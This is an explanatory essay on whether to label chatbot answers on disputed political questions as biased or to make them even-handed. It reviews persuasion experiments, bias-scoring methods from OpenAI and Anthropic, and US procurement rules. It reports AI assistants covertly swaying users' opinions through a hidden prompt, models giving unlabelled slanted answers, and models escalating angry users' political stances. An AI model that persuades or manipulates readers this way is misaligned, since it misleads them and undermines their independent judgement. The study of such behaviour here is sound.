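# Labelling AI answers as biased instead of promising neutrality: disclaimers, bias scores and their effect on readers

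## What a bias label is and what it would have to do

A bias label is a notice, placed beside an AI system's answer, that the answer is or may be biased. The answers come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and concern subjects on which people disagree for political or moral reasons, such as abortion, immigration or wages. A developer worried about the influence of biased answers can try to make them even-handed, or can leave them as they are and label them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls labelling "output transparency" and lists it among eight ways to get closer to neutrality, which the paper argues no system can fully reach.

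Bias labels are useful only if slanted AI text changes people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that it does in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. A hidden prompt made the assistant argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491 people). In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, against 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes. GPT-3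 is long out of date and the participants were writing, not just reading, so the numbers are a poor guide to how much a current chatbot sways its readers. The study does show that slant can sway people who haven't been warned about it, and later experiments added warnings to assistants of this kind.

### Slant, neutrality and balance

Slant is the direction in which an answer favours one side of a disputed question. An answer can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of how AI systems report the news, counts omissions and a heavier burden of proof for one side among the signs of a political lean.

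Neutrality is harder to identify. Fisher and colleagues define it as impartiality, meaning the system does not favour some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can find a position that meets this definition, because the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

Researchers who want to measure neutrality therefore use a measurable substitute. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the approval of people who disagree with each other. An answer's approval from the two sides is s₁ and s₂, each between 0 and 1. The paper first excludes any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without displeasing the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂. The first condition matters as much as the second,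 because a flat refusal to answer might annoy both sides equally and so have no slant, but still be a bad answer.

A balanced answer here means one that presents the main reasonable positions fairly. Stray and colleagues had a model write such answers in a fixed format, with one short paragraph from each side's perspective followed by a sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. Someone still has to decide which positions count as reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who, they note, deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague.

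### One answer under five notices

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage and gets this invented reply:

> Yes. A higher minimum wage gives more money to people who need it, and they spend it close to home. Better-paid workers also stay longer in their jobs, which saves employers the cost of hiring and training. Anyone who works full time should earn enough to live on.

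The reply is slanted because it leaves out everything an opponent would bring up, such as employers who respond by cutting hours or hiring fewer beginners, even though an advocate could defend every sentence in it. A developer could put any of five notices beside the reply.

| Kind of notice | Invented wording | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes and may be biased." | Something could be wrong with the answer |
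| AI-generated label | "An AI wrote this text." | The author is a machine |
| Directional label | "This answer favours raising the minimum wage." | Which side the answer helps |
| Intent disclosure | "The operator instructed this AI to persuade you to support a higher minimum wage." | Somebody set out to change the reader's mind, and in which direction |
| Bias score | "Slant: +70, on a scale from −100 (against an increase) to +100 (for)." | Which side the answer helps, and how strongly |

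General disclaimers vary in how much they tell the reader. The familiar one in chat windows says only that the model can make mistakes. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed people a fuller warning before a political conversation with a chatbot. It said that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Both are general disclaimers because neither indicates the direction of any bias, but they may not work equally well.

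From the AI-generated label a reader learns about authorship and nothing else. The same words would be just as true beside a balanced answer.

Directional labels address the problem more closely than general ones. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) compares the two experimentally. Some participants saw a message that the AI was biased towards the party they oppose, others saw a message about bias with no direction, and a control group saw no message.

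An intent disclosure also gives a direction, but only the one the operator intended, so readers have to guess how far the text in front of them follows it. Jakesch and colleagues note that a model may be opinionated by accident, in which case there is no instruction to disclose. A model may also follow an instruction only some of the time. When the same researchers had people rate a sample of their assistant's suggestions, 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that completed a sentence the participant had begun.

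Only the bias score measures how biased an answer is, so it needs a scale. One possible scale is the gap in approval between the two sides. If 80% of supporters and 30% of opponents approved of the minimum-wage reply, it would score 50. But a refusal that only 10% of each side approved of would score zero, which would look perfect on a gauge. *NewsBench* assumes that neutrality can't be defined by a single number, and separately judges whether an answer meets a set of neutrality rules and, if it doesn't, which way it leans.

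### A label on one answer and a description of a whole system

All five notices appear beside a particular answer. Developers can also publish documentation of the system that produced it, such as a report that its answers to several hundred political questions leaned left on average. Fisher and colleagues treat this as a separate technique, system transparency, because it describes everything the system produces. Such documentation could help an organisation choose a chatbot for its staff, but it is much less useful to the person reading about the minimum wage.

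A developer who labelled every answer with the system's average lean would sometimes mislead readers, because leans vary by subject. Across 20 disputed American issues, Stray and colleagues found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's lean switched between liberal and conservative from issue to issue. On a few issues, most of the models' default answers fell on the conservative side. Answers also vary by chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so even a system that is neutral on average can sometimes give a slanted answer.

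A message about an AI as a whole can also serve as a label on a single conversation, as the messages in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* did.

### What the reader has to do

A bias label doesn't change the answer, so it can help only by changing how the reader judges it. In 1994 Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke gave the name "mental contamination" to unwanted judgements caused by mental processing that people are unaware of or cannot control. *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) summarises four conditions for undoing it. People must be aware of the unwanted process, be motivated to correct for it, know the direction and magnitude of the bias, and have enough control and mental resources to adjust. A reader who doesn't meet all four conditions will correct wrongly or not at all.

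People often don't notice when an AI assistant is biased. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants whose assistant argued for their own view noticed that its suggestions were imbalanced. When it argued against their view, 30% noticed, and more than half still agreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. A directional label, an intent disclosure or a score could help here. A label saying that text is AI-generated helps only readers who already suspect AI of bias, and the participants, who knew they were using a writing assistant, mostly credited it with expertise. A general disclaimer is more useful than that label but less useful than the other three. Kenyon and Beaulac describe a "bias blind spot", in which people accept that a bias exists, and even that they are prone to it, but still believe they are not showing it right now. Readers probably treat a chatbot's disclaimer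 the same way, agreeing that AI can be biased but seeing no sign of it in the answer they are reading.

Wilson and Brekke's first condition concerns the reader's own judgement, whereas a label concerns the text, and a reader can notice a slant in the text without thinking that it has influenced them. When Jakesch and colleagues asked about both, participants who disagreed with the assistant noticed its slant more often than those who agreed with it, but fewer of them thought that it had influenced their argument (about 20%, compared with 34%).

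No notice can make readers want to correct for bias. A supporter of a higher minimum wage may be pleased to read that the answer favours one. The intent disclosure is the most likely to prompt some resistance, since people tend to push back when they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand based their warnings on this theory.

To correct for a bias, readers also need to know its direction and size. A general disclaimer or an "AI-generated" label gives neither, so a willing reader of an answer on raising the minimum wage does not know whether to shift towards the opponents or the supporters, and can do little except trust the whole answer less. A directional label or an intent disclosure gives the direction. A score adds a size, but it measures the slant of the text, while the reader needs to know how far the text has moved their own view. A text scored +70 could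 have shifted that view by two points or by twenty.

The last condition, being able to adjust, may be the hardest to meet. Cain's dissertation on advisers who disclose their conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their estimates followed the phone numbers, even though everybody could see that these were irrelevant. Knowing that information is worthless does not remove its effect. According to Kenyon and Beaulac, seriously thinking through alternatives to one's own view works best, but people seldom manage it without help. A balanced answer gives that help by including the arguments that the minimum-wage reply left out, and none of the five notices includes them.

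Cain adds a requirement unrelated to the reader's skill: the disclosure must not itself cause harm that the reader fails to correct.

### Measuring what a label removes

Experimenters usually ask people for their view on a scale from 0 to 100, let them read or chat, and then ask again. The difference is the attitude shift. To judge a label they compare the shift in a group that saw it with the shift in a group that did not:

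share removed = 1 − (shift with the label ÷ shift without the label)

In an invented example, two groups both start at 50 on raising the minimum wage. One reads the slanted reply without a label and moves to 60, a shift of 10 points. The other reads it under a directional label and moves to 56, a shift of 6. The label reduces the shift by 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Orchinik and Rand report their results this way, as a percentage reduction relative to the control group.

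This measure is flawed because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. In Orchinik and Rand's studies, the chatbot argued against each participant's starting position, except for people near the middle of the scale, so some of this drift would look like persuasion. They warn that their raw shifts are not clean estimates of persuasion, though the comparison between warned and unwarned groups is sound. The drift adds the same amount to both groups' shifts, so the share of persuasion that the warning removes looks smaller than it is.

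### Why the balanced answer is the right comparison

A share removed of 100% would be a success only if readers had nothing to learn from the answer. The slanted reply on the minimum wage contains real considerations, and a reader who had never thought about staff turnover might sensibly become a little more favourable after hearing about it.

Suppose a third group reads a balanced answer and moves from 50 to 54. Because that is where a fair hearing leaves these readers, an ideal label would leave readers of the biased answer at 54 too, which in this example means removing exactly 60% of the shift. The directional label removed 40% and left its group at 56, two points too high. A harsher label that held readers at 51 would remove 90%, but they would end three points too low, having discounted good arguments along with the slant.

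Readers who are told about a bias may overcorrect for it. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke survey studies that drew people's attention to a source of bias. In some studies awareness removed the bias, while in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. In priming studies, an experimenter brings an idea such as kindness to mind, and people then rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When people realised that the idea was in their heads for arbitrary reasons, they often rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would have.

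An experiment can detect this only if some participants read a balanced answer. Orchinik and Rand compared people who had a warning with people who had none, but all of them talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade. That design can show how much a label reduces the shift, but not whether readers who saw the label ended up too close to the chatbot's side or too far from it.

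## The case for labelling biased answers instead of promising neutral ones

A balanced answer is a useful standard only if developers can produce one, and Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so perfectly. The strongest case for labels builds on that doubt. If no answer on a disputed subject is neutral, developers who promise neutrality will sometimes break that promise, and readers who believed them will have had no reason to be on guard. Developers can keep the more modest promise of saying which way an answer leans. Readers still get a direct answer and decide for themselves what to make of it.

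The paper is more cautious than this. It recommends balanced answers to ordinary questions of opinion, and labels mainly when the user has told the system to take a side.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues first argue that the political spectrum has no neutral midpoint. A compromise answer on the minimum wage, such as raising it slowly, disagrees both with people who want a large increase and with people who want none. Neutrality also involves values of its own, such as tolerance and civility.

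No single opinion is neutral, but an answer that sets out several opinions without choosing between them doesn't need a midpoint. Deciding which opinions to include still requires judgement, but it takes sides less than picking a winner does. Fisher and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept its underlying values. In this form, the justification for a political principle doesn't assume that one idea of the good life is superior.

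The missing midpoint is also a problem for bias scores, because somebody has to choose which answer counts as zero. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (rsokolsnyder, 2026), a researcher's blog post, makes a similar complaint about existing studies of bias. Many of them measure a model's distance from a supposed centre, using quizzes designed to tell people where they themselves stand. Directional labels don't need a midpoint, because anybody can see that the invented minimum-wage reply supports an increase.

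To support their argument about silence, Fisher and colleagues cite international conflicts, where neutrality often benefits the stronger nation. The comparison with a chatbot is loose. A country that stays out of a war withholds help that the weaker side may need. When a chatbot declines to discuss the minimum wage, the effect depends on what the person reads instead, which Fisher and colleagues don't measure. The argument also applies only to systems that decline to answer.

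A third argument is that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. But a reader who knows neither can still compare what the answer includes with what it leaves out. Checking whether a label is accurate would require the same comparison.

The technical arguments concern how developers build language models. They train a model on huge amounts of text by people with opinions, then adjust it using people's ratings of sample answers. Both the writers and the raters can pass their views on to the model, often unintentionally. This explains where slant comes from, but it doesn't prove that developers can't remove it. Fisher and colleagues call complete removal "an unsolved research challenge", which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

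The randomness in a model's choice of words is harder to remove, which is a good reason to check each answer instead of relying on the average. It is a weaker reason to label answers, because a program that can detect a slant and its direction could also have the model rewrite the answer.

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, which is why they think approximations are worth pursuing. But this idea also weakens the case for labels. If a fairer answer is available, the impossibility of a perfectly fair one doesn't justify giving a slanted answer with a label.

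Some of the paper's other points support labels more directly, because they question whether neutrality is desirable at all. An answer that covers every view can overload the reader. The evidence may also be better on one side, so that treating the sides equally means including misinformation. A one-sided answer may then be more accurate, and readers who discounted it because it was correctly labelled as one-sided would be worse informed.

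Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. This preference may be a reason to offer opinionated chatbots, but readers who enjoy agreement are unlikely to act on a bias label.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

The paper defines output transparency, its name for labelling a biased answer, as

M(x) = {y_i, b(i)}

Here M is the AI system, x is the user's question or instruction, and M(x) is the system's response. The letter i stands for a particular bias, y_i for an answer with that bias, and b(i) for a description of the bias. In the minimum-wage example, x is the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", i is a lean towards raising it, y_i is the invented reply, and b(i) is the notice "This answer favours raising the minimum wage." The curly brackets mean that the user receives both the reply and the notice.

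The definition of a balanced answer, which the paper calls reasonable pluralism, looks similar:

M(x) = {y_1, y_2, …, y_m}

Here m is the number of reasonable viewpoints. If there are two, the user receives the cases for and against a higher minimum wage. With a label, the user receives one of these cases and a description of its lean.

The formula doesn't require b(i) to be accurate or specify how detailed it must be. Fisher and colleagues count even the familiar warning that a model can make mistakes as a subtle form of output transparency, although that warning doesn't describe any bias and so, on a strict reading, doesn't fit their definition. A system also satisfies the formula just by displaying the description, whether or not any reader notices it or changes their mind because of it.

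Somebody also has to identify the bias before an answer can be labelled. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a model could examine its own output for bias, but warn that this could amplify the bias.

### Labelling compared with refusal, avoidance and balance

Fisher and colleagues compare labelling with three other ways of handling a single answer: refusing to answer, avoiding the question, and giving a balanced answer. Avoidance means giving a related response that doesn't address the question. In their example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the AI replies that schools serve students aged 5 to 18.

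They judge each technique on five criteria. Utility means the user gets helpful information they can act on. Safety means the technique avoids harm to the user and others. Clarity means the response is transparent and easy to interpret. Fairness means the technique treats all viewpoints impartially, and user agency means the user controls what information they get.

| Technique | Utility | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
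|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Balanced answer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled biased answer | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A labelled answer fails on safety because its biased content can still do harm. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which models influenced people who knew about the bias. A labelled answer also fails on fairness because the label doesn't present the other side's view.

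More surprisingly, the balanced answer fails on safety too, probably because presenting opposing views as equals makes a weak one look as credible as a strong one, a problem the paper calls "both-sidesism". Balanced answers are also less clear because they tend to be long and can include irrelevant material just to cover every view.

Every technique meets exactly three of the five criteria, so the table doesn't show which is best. The only difference between labelling and balance is that labelling gains clarity and loses fairness. Even that gain depends on the label, since a general disclaimer adds little.

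Fisher and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement and didn't test the techniques on users, and some ratings are open to dispute. For instance, they give refusal a "yes" for fairness, although they also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. In *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on their paper, they call for more work on which techniques are feasible and which ones users value.

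### What models did in early 2025

Fisher and colleagues also looked at which techniques models were already using. They asked ten models 150 political opinion questions, then asked them again with an instruction to answer as a US Republican or a US Democrat. All ten models are now out of date, so the results are historical. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Plain question: several views | Plain question: slanted, no label | Told to take a side: labelled | Told to take a side: several views |
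|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.33% | 0.67% | 83.89% | 16.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.99% | 2.01% | 92.62% | 5.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.13% | 20.81% | 97.99% | 0.67% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave several views on almost every plain question, and when it had to take a side, it labelled its slant more than 90% of the time. These results appear to support labelling.

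However, the standard for counting an answer as labelled was very low. GPT-4o sorted the answers into categories, and its instructions gave "As a vegan, I do not think it is right to eat meat" as an example of a labelled answer. A model told to answer as a Republican could therefore pass by beginning "As a Republican", even though the person who gave the instruction already knew that. The high percentages show that models stated the role they were playing, which is much less than warning a reader who doesn't know about the bias.

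The plain questions are a better test, because readers most need a label when they haven't asked for a slant. R1 gave unlabelled slanted answers to 20.81% of them and labelled ones to 1.34%, so roughly one in sixteen of its slanted answers had a label. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave slanted answers to 8.05% and labelled none of them.

Small differences in these figures mean little. Two people checked GPT-4o's sorting on 15 outputs from each set of questions and agreed with it 75% of the time on average. Agreement was 84% for the plain opinion questions, 75% for those with an assigned side, and only 50% for a separate set about universal human rights. GPT-4o sorted its own answers as well as the other models'. The 150 questions came in 20 wordings each, making 3,000 prompts, but the published percentages match what about 149 answers per model would give.

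### One-sided writing on request

People have ordinary reasons to ask for one-sided text, such as preparing for a debate or drafting a campaign speech. A balanced answer would be useless to them. This is the easiest case for labelling, because the user wants the slant.

OpenAI's published rules allow for such requests. They appear in its *Model Spec*, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to the list of rules in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version told models to "assume an objective point of view" and also to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both were user-level rules, meaning defaults that a user can change, so models were to answer objectively by default, but a user could ask for an argument for one side. The rules are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges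 in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models do not yet fully reflect them.

A user who asks an AI for a one-sided speech knows that it is one-sided, but the audience may not. Whatever the rules on caveats, the user can delete one before anyone else sees the text. To help the audience, a label would have to stay with the text after it leaves the chat window.

### Disclosing the slant of a whole system

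Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label", modelled on the labels on packaged food. It would break down a system's political lean by subject. A single score would hide the fact that a model might be left of centre on social questions but close to the middle on economic ones, or that it might favour or oppose the establishment. The label would also list possible sources of bias, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested the system. Users could choose the version for their own country and language, since left and right mean different things in different places.

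The difficulty with a bias label is deciding who chooses what goes on it. Fisher and colleagues consider a government mandate, like the one behind food labels in the United States, but note that a ruling party could abuse it, for example by requiring companies to report how far a model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have little money and usually can't force a company to take part.

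Support for disclosure also comes from the political right. The America First Policy Institute, an American think tank, wants Congress to require the largest developers to publish the values they build into their systems, the changes they make after initial training, and the results of tests for political neutrality. Its paper *AI Transparency* begins with an incident in February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator depicted America's Founding Fathers as black women. The public noticed because the pictures contradicted basic history, but the institute argues that no objective benchmark exists to expose a similar design choice in answers about policy. It also cites tests in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left.

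The institute doesn't want the government to decide what values a model should have. It expects disclosure to work through customers, who could switch to a competitor, and through the courts, where people suing a company could compare its conduct with what the rest of the industry has published. Neither route depends on readers correcting for bias during a conversation, so the proposal is less vulnerable than an answer label to the psychological problems Wilson and Brekke described.

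However, a developer that publishes its intentions can disclose only the slant it knows about. It can't list a slant that its raters introduced by accident, so the test results matter more than the statement of values. The institute itself complains that even OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude lack the detail outsiders would need to check whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

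In a blog post, rsokolsnyder proposes disclosing the sources behind an answer instead. The author and several colleagues studied ChatGPT's web searches on political figures and found that it repeatedly consulted Wikipedia but rarely cited it in the response. Readers who could see which sources a system used and which it passed over could judge its selection without a bias score.

### Can disclosure count as compliance in the United States?

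President Trump's executive order of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in some cases lets vendors disclose a slant instead of removing it. The order restricts federal agencies to language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to build in partisan or ideological judgements on purpose, unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

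This exception allows for disclosure, and the order also instructs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), specifications, evaluations or other documents. A developer that deliberately gives a model a political slant can therefore satisfy this part of the order by disclosing the slant. The order does not require a notice beside each answer.

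The disclosure exception applies only to judgements that developers build in on purpose. The general demand for neutral tools has no exception. The truth-seeking principle has none either, so a vendor couldn't excuse false answers by labelling them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the budget office's director in December 2025, gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. They must ask vendors for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests and the methods behind them. Because agencies don't have to ask for bias test results, a vendor can meet the minimum requirements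 without reporting any.

Under these instructions, an agency must obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies, so a vendor that hands over every document could still fail. Vought sets no numerical threshold for neutrality, but agencies can end a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem they have identified. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memorandum doesn't prohibit the purchase of any particular model. A Lawfare article objects that vendors may evaluate their own performance. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

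These documents go mainly to procurement officials, although the order's exception concerns what the end user can find out. A civil servant who asks the chatbot a question may never see them. A label on the answer would fit the words "readily accessible" better, but the government hasn't asked for one.

Agencies have since diverged somewhat. In October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them standard contract language listing the documents vendors must supply (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

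The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, softened its own contract clause that autumn. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency removed the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. They must still supply documentation tied to the order's principles on request (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was.

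The same clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret that phrase very differently. The tests examine a model's output, so a vendor that has disclosed a slant could still lose business over it, especially as the government may suspend use of the model at any time.

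## The case for making the answers even-handed instead of labelling them

A vendor that discloses a slant can still fail the government's tests because the slant is still in the answers. Labels in general have the same problem. They leave the biased text unchanged, so readers have to correct for it themselves, which few are well placed to do. A developer who reduces the slant does so for every reader, including those who never look at labels. A balanced answer also keeps its opposing arguments when someone copies it into an email.

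Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adds a moral reason in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), saying that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. On that view, labelling an answer as biased discloses the fault without correcting it.

All of this depends on developers being able to find and reduce slant. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test for it, but the two companies define balance differently.

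### How OpenAI scores bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles. On immigration, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The other four are a mildly liberal version, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged version of each. The charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes a claim that the country is being invaded. A model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same across versions.

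OpenAI then looked through its models' answers for recurring signs of bias and settled on five.

| Kind of bias | What counts |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Taking up the user's political stance and amplifying it |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
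| Asymmetric coverage | Favouring one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

The invented minimum-wage reply would lose points for personal expression because it opens with "Yes", and for asymmetric coverage because it leaves out the opponents.

Finally, a second model grades every answer for each kind of bias and gives an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grader was GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models being tested. To check the grader, OpenAI wrote its own examples of good answers, and even those didn't score zero.

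The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. They showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Most of the bias took the form of personal opinions, lopsided coverage or escalation.

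This breakdown helps the developer see what to change. Labels are less useful against escalation, which happens when a user arrives angry and the model responds in the same tone, because such a user is unlikely to want to correct for the bias.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, about 575 of every 10,000 responses would be political, and one biased response in 10,000 would mean one in 575 political responses. That is still rare, but the calculation is rough and depends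 on OpenAI's own grader.

These results are for GPT-5 in October 2025. A year later, outside researchers were testing GPT-6.1 Sol, so the scores are better evidence that OpenAI can measure and reduce bias than evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now.

### How Anthropic compares opposite requests

Anthropic's method uses pairs of requests. One might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and the other for an essay against it. The test of November 2025 had 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, among them essays, stories, jokes, analysis and requests for an opinion. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged both answers in each pair on three criteria:

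- Even-handedness: both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- Opposing perspectives: the answers acknowledge the other side through caveats, counterarguments or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals: the model declines to help with a request.

Even-handedness is the main score. Anthropic published new figures for two Claude models in April 2026 and reported 99% for three more in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

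| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

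Anthropic regards the top four models of November 2025 as about equal. GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to the set-up. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt but GPT-5 without one, and acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Llama did have its system prompt and scored 66%, which is too large a gap to dismiss as easily.

The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also tried 36 mirrored pairs of its own on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A judge from outside Anthropic found the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is consistent with a score of 99%, but also with a lower one, because a model that was even-handed on 95% of pairs would get a perfect 36 about one time in six.

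A high score for even-handedness is easy to misread, because it measures fairness between users who want opposite things, and much less whether any one answer is balanced. Two completely one-sided essays pass if they are equally good. In November 2025, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 95% for even-handedness, although Opus acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses and Sonnet in 35%. Somebody who reads only the essay arguing for a higher minimum wage gets a slanted text from a model with a nearly perfect score. OpenAI's test is closer to what that reader needs because it penalises lopsided coverage within a single answer, but it too makes an exception when the user has asked for one side.

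Anthropic tries to make Claude's answers even-handed in two ways. It uses the system prompt to tell Claude to offer balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering political opinions. During training, it rewards responses that fit a set of written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic calls the training experimental and says the system prompt isn't foolproof. Claude's rising scores are encouraging, but so much else changes between models that the scores don't measure how much either method contributed.

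### What American readers noticed

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Because Democrats saw it too, the perceived slant is harder to attribute to Republicans' politics. Raters found OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

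One question was whether to abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer favored abolition because execution rules out a second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw that answer as left-leaning. The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Raters found such answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them and to say they would use the model.

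This is good evidence for the even-handed approach, because the remedy was only an instruction and readers had nothing to correct. But the study measured how answers looked to people, and an answer can look neutral and still mislead. Hall accepts that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. The ratings also don't show that neutral answers changed opinions less. If some slant remains, the extra trust could do harm by making readers less wary of it.

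Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) reports that a rerun on models available in late summer 2025 gave similar results, with Grok now rated the most left-leaning. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the answers they considered unslanted highest for quality. Hall concludes that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. That may be too generous, because people are probably slower to call an answer slanted when they agree with it, so raters may have considered some answers unslanted simply because they liked them.

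### A definition that doesn't need a midpoint

If the impossibility arguments are right and neutrality is incoherent, these tests don't measure progress towards a real goal. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, offers a definition designed to avoid this problem. Stray first rejects two more obvious definitions.

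One definition of neutrality is that an AI should persuade nobody. A developer could train a model this way by measuring how far each conversation shifts people's voting intentions and penalising any shift. But the model would then learn to keep people from changing their minds, by hiding good arguments or even lying. Another definition is objectivity, meaning sticking to the facts, but a factual answer can still be slanted by what it leaves out.

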